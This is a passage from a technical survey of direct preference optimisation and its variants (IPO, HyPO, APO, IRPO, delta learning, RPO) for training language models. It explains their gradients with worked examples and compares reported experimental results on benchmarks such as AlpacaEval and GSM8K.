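so it trains every margin towards the same finite number. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, set out the gradients of many such losses side by side. Where DPO has the factor βσ(−βm), IPO has

2 ( 1/(2τ) − m ).

With τ = 0.1, the target margin is 5. The factor is 10 at a margin of 0, 2 at a margin of 4, and zero at the target. At a margin of 8 it is −6, so training makes the rejected response more likely relative to the chosen one. DPO's factor becomes tiny at large margins but never changes sign.

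The target equals IPO's optimal margin under exact probabilities in the earlier example, where one response always beats the other. If judges disagree and the same pair appears with both labels, a smaller margin, (2q − 1)/(2τ), minimizes the total squared error, where q is the share of verdicts for the more popular response. With q = 0.75 and τ = 0.1, that margin is 2.5.

IPO's finite target for each pair's margin limits overfitting to responses that won by chance, but a pair at its target contributes no gradient, however much the policy could still improve. If the policy learns a much better kind of response and nearly stops writing the rejected one, the pair's margin may exceed the target, and IPO will then partly undo the change.

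*Explicit Preference Optimization* points out that with almost any set of labels, both losses fall as the margin moves away from zero, its value when π equals π_ref. Training therefore changes the policy even on prompts where π_ref is already optimal. The paper also proves a more general result for a family of losses that includes both. Under mild conditions, if minimising such a loss brings the policy closer to the optimum on prompts where π_ref is poor, it also moves the policy away from the optimum on prompts where π_ref is optimal.

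### Pairs on which the reference policy is wrong

The margin is the difference between two log-ratios,

m = a − a_ref, with a = log( π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x) ),

where a_ref is the same quantity for π_ref. If π_ref prefers the rejected response, a_ref is negative, and the margin becomes positive while the policy still prefers the rejected response too.

Suppose β = 0.1 and a_ref = −10, so π_ref makes the rejected response about 22,000 times as likely as the chosen one. When the policy gives them equal probability (a = 0), the scaled margin is 1 and DPO's weight has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.27. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this "premature satisfaction".

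In 2024, Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8b with DPO and found that when the loss on held-out pairs reached its minimum, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs it originally ranked wrongly. They also proved that the policy ranks a pair correctly exactly when its DPO loss is at most −log σ(−β a_ref). With β = 0.1, that threshold is 0.31 for a_ref = −10 and 0.007 for a_ref = −50. The average loss can therefore be low while the policy still ranks many pairs wrongly.

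Four public models of the time, including Llama 2 Chat, had ranking accuracies of only 40% to 42% on one validation set. Perfect optimisation would typically have given them 93% to 99%. But ranking accuracy is a poor measure of quality, and the paper doesn't recommend it as one. Chosen responses tend to be longer, which lowers their total probability. After an adjustment for length, the four models scored 53% or 54%.

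Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces a_ref with zero whenever it is negative:

−log σ( β( a − max{0, a_ref} ) ).

In the example, HyPO's weight is still 0.5 when the policy gives both responses equal probability. HyPO and DPO are identical on pairs where π_ref already gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

DPO's smaller weight can be appropriate, because the KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near π_ref. If 73% of judges prefer the chosen response in this example, DPO's optimum for the pair gives both responses equal probability. HyPO would keep raising the chosen response's relative probability until it was about 22,000 times as likely as the rejected one, because HyPO in effect removes the part of the penalty that works against the label. That helps if π_ref ranks the responses wrongly, but π_ref may also give a good response a low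 probability merely because it is long or unusually worded.

In the most controlled test, Yuan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each loss, DPO and HyPO, and kept all other settings the same. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 labelled comparisons. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs was 55.9% for DPO and 60.4% for HyPO. HyPO's responses beat DPO's 55.9% of the time. Training took about seven hours with either loss.

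The paper's headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a version with two changes besides the new treatment of a_ref. This version subtracts a constant from every margin, which keeps the weights higher for longer, and its reference policy has already gone through another round of preference training. On two Llama models, it raised the average AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 32.1% to 41.0%. Without those two changes, the score was 36.8%, so the new treatment of a_ref accounts for about half the gain.

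HyPO is still needed with a better reference policy. Yuan and colleagues' strongest reference policy ranked the rejected response above the chosen one in about 45% of the UltraFeedback pairs.

HyPO can extract more from a developer's existing labels, but it doesn't identify wrong ones. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that if π_ref disagrees with a label because the label is wrong, HyPO trains the policy harder on the error than DPO does. The weight HyPO gives a pair also shrinks eventually. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.119 once the policy makes the chosen response e^20 times as likely as the rejected one.

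### When both probabilities fall

As the Nemotron engineers saw, the margin can grow while both responses become less likely. Chen, Wu and colleagues trace this to the overlap between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Call these gradients g⁺ and g⁻. In a small DPO step, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

- chosen: |g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻
- rejected: g⁺·g⁻ − |g⁻|²

g⁺·g⁻ is usually positive because the two responses answer the same prompt and share much of their wording. A step that makes one less likely therefore tends to make the other less likely too. Suppose g⁺ has length 1, g⁻ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.7. The chosen response's log-probability then changes by 1 − 1.4 = −0.4 units, and the rejected response's changes by 1.4 − 4 = −2.6 units. The margin grows by 2.2 units and the pair's weight shrinks, even though the policy is now less likely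 to write the better response.

DPO gives the two gradients equal weight. In this example, the weight on g⁺ would have to be between 1.4 and 2.9 times the weight on g⁻ to keep the chosen response from losing probability and the rejected one from gaining it. Chen, Wu and colleagues propose reward calibration, which adjusts the two weights during training to make their ratio more likely to fall in such a range. It often kept the chosen response from losing probability, and it improved benchmark scores in several of the settings they tried.

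But protecting the chosen response is the right aim only if that response is better than what the policy would otherwise write.

### Policies that already beat the chosen responses

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model whose responses usually deserve 9 out of 10. In its training pairs, the chosen responses deserve 8 and the rejected ones 6. Making the chosen responses more likely can lower the model's quality, even though every label is correct. The example is realistic because developers have often trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen responses.

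The responses A, B and C (rewards 0, 2 and 4) show why DPO's loss can't reflect the problem. Suppose the policy starts equal to π_ref, and the only pair has B chosen over A. The table compares two policies that training could produce, with β = 1.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 15% | 80% | 0.69 | 3.50 |
| B becomes more likely | 1% | 30% | 69% | 0.10 | 3.36 |
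| B becomes less likely | 0.3% | 9% | 90.7% | 0.10 | 3.81 |

Both trained policies make B 30 times as likely as A, so they have the same loss and the same weight, 0.09, even though one is worse than the starting policy and the other is better.

Anchored preference optimisation (APO) adds the missing direction to the loss. Let r(y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) be the implied reward of a stored response. There are two main versions:

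- **APO-zero** minimises −σ(r(y⁺)) + σ(r(y⁻)), which makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely.
- **APO-down** minimises σ(r(y⁺)) − σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), which makes both less likely, and the rejected one more so.

APO-zero suits data where the chosen responses are better than the policy's own, while APO-down suits data where they are worse. At the start of training with APO-down, the gradients of the loss's two terms cancel for the chosen response, so training lowers only the rejected response's probability. As the gap between the two responses widens, the second term's gradient shrinks, and training starts to lower the chosen response's probability too.

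D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on several sets of about 32,000 pairs and measured the change in its score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the average change in percentage points over 18 saved versions of the model, with the best version's change in brackets.

| Who wrote the chosen responses | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
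|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly weaker models | −0.74 (1.10) | −1.99 (0.80) | 0.64 (2.70) |
| The model itself | 0.56 (4.00) | 0.02 (4.65) | 1.60 (3.65) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, revising the model's response | −1.68 (0.55) | 2.93 (7.65) | −5.22 (−1.05) |

APO-down did best when the chosen responses were mostly weaker than the model, and it made the model worse when they were stronger. The evidence of harm is firmer because the harm recurred on a second set of questions, where APO-down lowered the average score by 3.61 points and APO-zero raised it by 4.39. The benefit with weaker responses is less certain. APO-down gained an average of 3.52 points on the second set, compared with 2.85 for DPO, but DPO gained slightly more on AlpacaEval 2.0.

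The choice between the two versions depends on whether the policy is better than the chosen responses, which can't be determined from the labels. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues judged this from public rankings of the models that wrote those responses. A developer without such rankings would need at least a few new comparisons. Using one version for a whole dataset is also crude, since some chosen responses will be better than the policy's own and others worse. As the policy improves during training, the right choice can change from APO-zero to APO-down.

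Even when APO-down is the right choice, it only identifies responses that should become less likely. In the example, the probability removed from these responses went to C, but the loss would have been the same if it had gone to D. APO's gradients also shrink as the probabilities of the stored responses move away from their original values, regardless of how good the policy is.

### Changing the implied reference

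Another option is to replace π_ref in the loss. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, penalise divergence from π_w, the distribution of chosen responses, on the grounds that it is usually better than π_ref. They also subtract β log π_l from the reward, where π_l is the distribution of rejected responses. The optimum is

π*(y) ∝ ( π_w(y) / π_l(y) ) exp( r(y) / β ),

so the ratio π_w/π_l takes the place that π_ref has in DPO. Nobody knows either distribution, but a second model can estimate their ratio. Jang and colleagues train this model, a discriminator, to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. If d(y) is the probability it gives to y being a chosen response, the estimate of the ratio is d/(1 − d).

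When both responses in each pair come from μ, the chosen responses have the distribution 2μ(y)w(y), as in the analysis of imitating winners, and the rejected ones have the distribution 2μ(y)(1 − w(y)). Their ratio is w(y)/(1 − w(y)), the odds that y beats a response from μ.

For example, if μ produces A and B half the time each, B's log-odds of winning exceed A's by 1.6. With β = 0.1, IRPO's weight on this pair is 0.54 when the policy assigns both responses equal probability, regardless of the probabilities π_ref assigns to them. DPO's weight was 0.27 when π_ref assigned the rejected response a much higher probability. IRPO removes the early loss of signal that HyPO addresses, and replaces HyPO's zero with an estimate of how far apart the two responses should be.

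But μ cancels from the ratio, which removes the information about which responses are fluent and ordinary. Under DPO, π_ref gives nonsense an extremely low probability, so the optimal policy does too. Under IRPO, only a low reward and poor odds of winning count against nonsense. The objective no longer keeps the policy near its starting point, though in practice the policy stays there because training is short.

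Jang and colleagues' proof that IRPO's change to the reward helps also depends on the strong assumption that π_ref never gives a better response a higher probability than a worse one. Taken literally, this would make nonsense at least as likely as any sensible response, which isn't true of a model that has learned to imitate good answers.

IRPO's experimental results are mixed. Its largest gain over DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 was with an instruction-tuned Mistral model, which had a win rate of 38.1% with IRPO and 22.7% with DPO. But IRPO's responses were twice as long, and correcting for length reduced the gain from 15.4 points to 2.7. On the base version of Mistral, IRPO scored below DPO after the correction (12.9% compared with 15.1%). A variant that divides each log-probability by the response's length kept responses shorter and scored 17.8%. IRPO's main practical advantage is that it has no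 more settings to tune than DPO.

The discriminator learns from the same fixed pairs as the policy, so it doesn't extend their coverage. These losses also don't measure damage to the policy's performance outside the pairs. Jang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 78.1% on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K before preference training. It scored between 51% and 57% after training with DPO, either form of IRPO, or either of two other methods.

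## Experiments on whether policies surpass their comparison data

DPO's loss doesn't determine how good the trained policy will be, so only experiments can show whether policies surpass their comparison data. An ideal test would score the responses in the comparison data and the trained policy's responses on the same scale. Few experiments do this. Most score the policy on benchmarks and judge the data either with a reward model or by the benchmark scores of the models that wrote the responses.

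### Better chosen responses give better policies

The main experimental support for a limit comes from Pan, Cai and colleagues' *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025). They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned on example answers. For each prompt, they gathered five responses from a range of models and ranked them by reward model score. They then ran DPO on pairs of different ranks. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. The starting model scored 12.7%.

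| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Raising the quality of the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while lowering the rejected response from high to worst added only 2.9. A better chosen response also widens the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. Better chosen responses added 8.7 points when the average gap was kept at about 3.5 on the reward model's scale. Widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4 points when the chosen responses stayed the same.

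Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses effectively set a ceiling on what the model can learn. Their results show that better chosen responses give a better policy, but they don't establish a ceiling, because the table would look similar if every policy ended up somewhat better than its chosen responses. Testing for a ceiling would have required scoring the trained policies' responses with the reward model that ranked the data, and they used benchmarks instead. Even the pairs of low over worst doubled the starting model's win rate. Chosen quality also had much less effect on some other tests. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, going from low to best raised the score from 79.3% to 80.4%.

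They also offer a theoretical argument. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, DPO's optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) ( π_w(y) / π_l(y) )^(1/β).

When β = 1 and the rejected responses come from π_ref, the optimum reduces to π_w, so the policy can at best match the chosen responses. But developers usually set β to 0.1 or less, which makes the exponent at least 10 and moves the optimum far beyond π_w. Similarly, one round of self-play fine-tuning at λ = 0.1 reached 98% when its target was 60%.

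A ceiling is more plausible when the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues show that for small β, the gradient in this set-up is close to the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, with a penalty for moving away from π_ref. When trained on the best UltraFeedback responses, the two methods reached similar win rates, 37.6% and 35.8%. This is evidence for the matching version of the claim in training that always labels the same stored responses as better than the policy's own.

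Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, explain why it helps to have excellent responses in the data. In one small training step, a response's log-probability changes in proportion to how often the response appears in the data, multiplied by the difference between its true probability of winning its comparisons and the probability the policy implies. An excellent response that appears in one pair in 1,000 therefore gets a hundredth of the update it would get if it appeared in one pair in ten, and a response that never appears gets no update.

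This result and a similar theorem by Pan and colleagues both assume that training on one response doesn't affect any others. That assumption doesn't hold for language models. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely. Any improvement beyond the stored responses has to come from this kind of generalisation, so a theorem that excludes it can't rule out such improvement.

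### Weak pairs that improved a stronger model

The strongest evidence against a ceiling comes from Geng, Ivison and colleagues' *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). The hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses (the delta) even if neither is better than what the model already writes. Training the model to imitate the chosen response would then have no benefit or make it worse, but training it to prefer that response to a worse one could still help.

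They started from the same Tülu model that Pan and colleagues used. One small model wrote all the chosen responses, and the next smaller model in its family wrote all the rejected ones. The researchers assumed that the larger model's response was better, so nobody judged the pairs. The table gives average scores on eleven benchmarks.

| Training pairs | Writer of rejected responses | Writer of chosen responses | Policy before | Policy after |
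|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 34.3 | 45.8 | 57.2 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 38.7 | 55.5 | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 45.8 | 57.5 | 57.2 | 63.4 |

In every case, the policy scored well above the model that wrote its chosen responses. The last result also slightly exceeded the 63.0 from training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, for which much larger models wrote the responses and GPT-4o judged them.

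The results vary by task, however. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 and the starting model scored 31.2. The trained policy scored 42.6, so it may simply have learned from a stronger model. Tasks on which both writers scored below the starting model give a cleaner test. On IFEval, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions, the two Qwen writers scored 44.2 and 64.0, and the policy rose from 71.3 to 78.6. On GSM8K, the two Llama writers scored 44.4 and 75.7, and the policy rose from 76.0 to 81.5.

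A weaker model can still write the better response to some prompts, so the data may have contained some responses that were better than the policy's own. Geng and colleagues removed this possibility in another experiment by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Supervised fine-tuning on the same responses instead lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2.

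This is the best-controlled evidence that a policy can surpass its chosen responses, but the gain is only 0.4 points. The gain may be small partly because Meta had already put this model through preference training, whereas the Tülu model had only learned from example answers and had more room to improve. About a third of the Tülu model's largest gain came from AlpacaEval 2.0, where its score rose from 12.2 to 36.1, so it may have partly learned a style of answering that judges like.

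### Does the gap or the chosen response matter more?

Geng and colleagues also trained the Tülu model on all 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The policy's average score rose with the quality gap between the paired responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. Once the chosen responses came from a model as good as the starting policy, better responses added little. Supervised fine-tuning, however, improved the policy only if the responses came from a stronger model, and the gains grew with that model's strength.

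This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, who found that the gap mattered little and the quality of the chosen answers mattered a lot. Different measures of success may explain part of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues' clearest effects are on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, and a reward model that ranks the training data may share some of that language model's preferences. Geng and colleagues' main results average over many tasks, most of which have correct answers.

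Results on AlpacaEval are also hard to reconcile with a ceiling set by the comparison data. When Pan and colleagues trained only on stored pairs, their best policy scored 36.5%, using the top-ranked of five responses to each prompt as the chosen one. Geng and colleagues started from the same model and reached 36.1% with chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter model that itself scored 17.8%. The two teams used different prompts and numbers of pairs, so their scores are only roughly comparable, but Geng and colleagues' policy clearly surpassed the model whose responses it learned to prefer.

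*Olmo 3* applies delta learning to a model that reasons at length before answering. The paper reports that DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score from 57.6 to 62.7 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and from 67.8 to 75.1 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. A few scores fell, including IFEval, from 77.9 to 75.9. These results don't test whether weak pairs can improve a stronger model, because Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses. Even the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 67.8 on AIME 2025, higher than Olmo 3 after DPO.

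### How a difference can point beyond both responses

The formula for DPO's optimum shows how two poor writers can improve a better policy. It multiplies the policy's probability for each response by π_w/π_l, the better writer's probability of producing that response divided by the worse writer's. The change therefore depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, not on how high either one is.

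This example reuses the responses A, B and C, with rewards 0, 2 and 4, and sets β = 1. The policy starts equal to π_ref. The table gives two cases in which the better writer's responses are the chosen ones and the worse writer's are the rejected ones.

| | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 10% | 30% | 60% | 3.00 |
| **Case 1:** better writer | 40% | 40% | 20% | 1.60 |
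| Worse writer | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.70 |
| Policy after training | 2% | 16% | 82% | 3.60 |
| **Case 2:** better writer | 20% | 75% | 5% | 1.70 |
| Worse writer | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Policy after training | 2% | 77% | 21% | 2.37 |

In case 1, the better writer seldom produces C, but it does so four times as often as the worse writer. Training multiplies the policy's probability of C by a larger factor than its probability of A or B, and the policy improves even though both writers are much worse than it is. Imitating the better writer would have lowered the expected reward to 1.60.

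In case 2, the gap in expected reward between the writers is again 0.90. But the better writer leads because it gives B instead of A, and it produces C less often than the worse writer. Training moves the policy from C to B, which lowers the expected reward. An average gap in quality is therefore not enough, because the better writer also has to be better in the way that the policy still needs to improve.

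If neither writer ever produced C, the data would contain no ratio for it, and the policy would have to generalise from A and B. T-REX generalised in a similar way when it learned from ranked, unsuccessful demonstrations and played better than any of them.

In both cases the optimum only reweights responses the policy could already write. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes offline preference optimisation in general as reshaping behaviour already available to the model. On this view, the Tülu model could already produce correct solutions to many of the GSM8K problems it used to get wrong, and training made those solutions more likely. This would count as surpassing the comparison data, but it might not extend to problems the model could never solve.

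### A geometric version of the argument

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model that sorts inputs into two classes. Each model is represented by an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and θ* represents a perfect model. If the inputs are spread equally in every direction, a model's accuracy depends only on its angle from θ*. An angle of 36° gives 80% accuracy, 54° gives 70%, and 72° gives 60%.

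Suppose a student with 80% accuracy learns to prefer the labels of a 70% teacher to those of a 60% teacher. On average, training moves the student's arrow in the direction

v = θ_c − θ_r,

where θ_c and θ_r are the arrows of the better and worse teachers, scaled to length 1. The part of v that points along θ* is cos 54° − cos 72° = 0.28. It is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate, however bad both are. The rest of v is the difference between the teachers' errors, and it pulls the student sideways.

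Write α_c, α_r and α_0 for the cosines of the angles that the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student make with θ*. Moving along v initially helps the student if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 s,

where s measures how far the sideways pull lines up with the student's existing errors. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so s is usually close to zero. With the accuracies in this example, 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of teacher pairs to improve the student.

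The guaranteed improvement can be very small. If the three models' errors are all perpendicular to one another, the student can improve only from 80.0% to 80.2%. If training continued indefinitely, its accuracy would fall to 57%, below both teachers, because its arrow would end up pointing along v. If the two teachers instead err in the same direction, still perpendicular to the student's errors, most of the sideways pull cancels and the student can reach 87.4%.

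This suggests why it may help to take both writers from the same family of models, since they probably share many faults. It also suggests stopping early, which the Olmo team found important for DPO. Language models are far more complicated than these arrows, and real errors aren't random, so the theorem shows how delta learning can work but not how often it will.

### Where the difference teaches the wrong thing

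A model trained on the difference between two responses may exaggerate that difference. Geng and colleagues demonstrated this using the number of bold section headings as the measure of quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 sections per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three sections reduced the average to 4.4, but DPO on pairs in which a three-section response was preferred to a two-section one raised it to 81.1, because the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. The policy far surpassed both responses on the researchers' measure, although a reader who preferred three sections to two would be unlikely to want 81.

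A large gap between the two models that write the responses can also be harmful, even when both are good. In the experiment with 21 pairings, the Tülu model got worse when Qwen 2.5 72B wrote the chosen responses and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. The probabilities of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the Tülu model learned to avoid good behaviour, because even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

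Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found a more general problem. When the same model writes every chosen response, the policy can learn to recognise that model's habits instead of its quality. Suppose a harmless habit such as using bullet points appears in a share p_c of the chosen writer's responses and a share p_r of the rejected writer's. Someone who looked only at that habit, and guessed when it didn't distinguish the two responses, would pick the chosen one with probability

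½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|.

If the shares are 90% and 30%, this is 0.80. Collecting more pairs from the same two writers doesn't reduce it. If many models write the responses and a judge picks the winners, the response with bullet points will sometimes win and sometimes lose, so bullet points predict the winner less reliably.

Curci and colleagues tested this on OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI. Training on its original preference data, in which a judge ranked responses from many models, raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Training on new responses to the same prompts from a single pair of models lowered the score by 0.14 points, on average across several pairs. Results were similar for six other models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

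The training records fit the explanation. Policies trained on single-pair data separated chosen from rejected responses about 27% more often, yet improved less on benchmarks. In the pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen response was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the original data. For one pair of models, formatting alone perfectly distinguished their answers to GSM8K problems.

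The chosen responses were often much better than the policy's own, as when Qwen3-32B wrote them for a 1-billion-parameter model, but the policy stopped improving well before it matched them. DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the policy learns to separate the two responses, whichever feature it uses to do so. The policy could therefore reduce the loss early without learning what made the chosen responses better.

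As a remedy, Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models and ranked the models by benchmark scores instead of using a judge. This raised the average gain from 0.55 to 1.45 points for one model and from 0.82 to 2.00 for another. It helped a third slightly and a fourth not at all, and all the gains remained well below those from the judged data. The labels were also now based on benchmark scores rather than model size, so variety may not account for all the improvement.

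These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who found that a single Qwen pair raised the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly more than its original judged data did. The trained model's size can't fully explain the discrepancy, since Curci and colleagues also trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The teams used different writers, benchmarks and versions of DPO's loss, and neither tested which of these differences matters.

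### Do the labels need to be right?

On reasoning tasks, it is unclear what the policy learns from the difference between chosen and rejected responses. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on mathematics problems. They ran DPO with chosen responses from a weak 7-billion-parameter model and rejected responses from a 3-billion-parameter model in the same family. This helped about as much as DPO on correct and incorrect solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Supervised fine-tuning on the 7-billion-parameter model's responses made the policy worse.

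The next experiment used solutions from a single smaller model, Nemotron-4B, and varied whether the chosen and rejected ones reached the right answer. The policy's average on mathematics tests began at about 71.1%. It rose to 73.0% when the chosen solutions were correct and the rejected ones incorrect, and to 71.9% when both were incorrect. The average rose even when the chosen solutions were incorrect and the rejected ones correct.

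Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. This fits their finding that the 1,000 to 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality can be enough to improve the model. But it doesn't easily explain why reversed pairs help, because a solution that reaches the wrong answer usually contains worse reasoning. Some of the gain may come from an effect of DPO that is unrelated to which response is better, such as a change in length or format. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, reversing the pairs made the model worse, so this effect isn't universal. Gains of one or two points from weak pairs are therefore poor evidence that a policy has learned what makes a response better, unless the experiment includes reversed pairs for comparison.

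### Fresh responses and fresh labels

In the experiments described so far, all the responses came from a fixed dataset, except in Pan and colleagues' test, which used rejected responses from the current policy. Training on new responses usually works better, but "online" training can change the responses, the labels or both.

| Set-up | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs | Stored | Stored |
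| DPO after relabelling | Stored | New |
| RLHF with a fixed reward model | New | Predicted from stored labels |
| Online training with a judge | New | New |

New labels alone made little difference in the one direct test. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset, whose original labels assumed that the larger model's response was better in each pair. GPT-4o agreed with those labels on 80.5% of pairs. Training on its labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the original labels.

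*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied the effect of new responses without new labels. Its online methods, like standard RLHF, use a reward model fitted only to the stored comparisons. Offline methods have access to the same human judgements, so any advantage of the online methods must come from how the policy uses those judgements.

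In the experiments, sampling new responses from the policy during training generally helped, especially when the best responses were unlikely under π_ref. A policy trained on its own samples can move towards those responses gradually, because each step makes slightly better responses common enough to sample next time. Lowering the probability of poor responses, as DPO does, also helped, and doing both helped more than doing either alone. When π_ref already gave the best responses a high probability, supervised training on good stored responses could be enough.

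This is evidence against the strictest form of the coverage argument, because a fixed set of comparisons can guide a policy through responses that nobody compared. But such guidance works only as far as the reward model generalises correctly. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. It trains a weak language model on stored human comparisons, then uses it to label new pairs for a stronger one. When the responses are mapped by meaning and wording, the stronger model's new responses fall in a different region from the stored ones, so the weak model has to label text unlike anything it learned from.

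Pan and colleagues replaced some of the rejected responses in their stored pairs with responses from the model they were about to train. When these made up 10% of the data, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with good chosen responses, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones. Increasing the share to 20% didn't help further. The new responses give the policy examples of its own mistakes, but they are less useful when the chosen responses aren't much better.

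### A set-up with a known judge

Benchmarks only indirectly measure how well a policy satisfies the judge. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, avoids this problem by treating a large reward model as the true judge. A Llama 3 model, fine-tuned on example answers, writes several responses to each of 120,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response the judge scores highest becomes the chosen response, and a random other response becomes the rejected one. After training, the same judge scores the policy's new responses, so researchers can check directly whether the policy has surpassed the best responses in its data.

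In an early experiment, the policy earned higher rewards when its training prompts resembled the test prompts than when they were synthetic. MT-Bench, a popular conversation benchmark, was too noisy to detect the difference, so small benchmark gains and losses in other studies may be equally uninformative.

Their framework, reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), also addresses the information that a "which is better" label leaves out. It minimises a measure of distance D between two gaps,

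D[ βm, η( r*(y⁺) − r*(y⁻) ) ],

where m is the margin, r* is the reward from a separate reward model, and η sets the scale. A pair in which the chosen response is far better therefore gets a larger target than a pair in which it is only slightly better. With suitable choices of D, DPO is the special case in which every target is infinite, and IPO the case in which every target is the same finite number.

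RPO can use stored responses or sample several new ones from the policy at each step. Sun and colleagues report that an online version outperformed existing algorithms. The new responses come with new labels if the reward model is the true judge, but not if it was fitted to stored comparisons. The study therefore varies the quality of the reward model separately from the source of the responses.

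### Perfect labels and saturating objectives

Zhang and Ranganath's experiment with Pythia-2.8b allows a similar separation, because the policy wrote new responses in every run. In a third of the runs, the labels came from the same judge that later measured the win rate, so they were perfect by definition. In the other runs, the labels came from models trained on stored comparisons to predict that judge's verdicts, which they did with 80% to 85% accuracy.

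Perfect labels did not improve the win rate. Averaging Zhang and Ranganath's published results gives a win rate of 53.6% with the true judge, and 57.6% and 58.0% with the two kinds of fitted model. The highest win rate in any run, 70.5%, also came from a fitted reward. Better labels are unlikely to make the task harder in principle, so the most likely explanation is that the training algorithm used them poorly. This agrees with the finding that the training loss predicted the win rate far better than the source of the labels or the choice of objective did.

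In the same results, the log-odds objective, which doesn't saturate, gave an average of 56.6%. The plain win rate and the logarithm, which both saturate, gave 59.7% and 53.0%. The order varied between datasets and settings, and many results have standard errors of three or four points. These averages therefore don't show that a saturating objective is better, only that it wasn't a handicap for policies that won at most about 70% of their comparisons.

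To test saturation directly, researchers could take a policy that already wins about 98% of its comparisons against a weak μ, then train one copy against that μ and another against a stronger one. With a known judge like the one in the NVIDIA study, they could compare the two copies by average reward.

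## Replacing the fixed comparison responses during training

Comparison responses closer to the policy's own level restore the training signal that is lost when the comparison responses are weak, as the worked example with rewards 4 and 8 showed. Developers training their best model seldom have a stronger one to compare it with, but they can always use the policy's own responses. These match the policy's level exactly, and win probability rises fastest with reward when the two responses being compared have equal rewards.

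### Moving the opponent and the reference

The simplest scheme repeats IPO's update with the latest policy π_t in place of both μ and π_ref:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp( w_t(y) / τ ).

Here w_t(y) is the probability that y beats a response from π_t. The update shifts probability from responses that rarely win to those that often do, and the next round compares every response with those from the improved policy.

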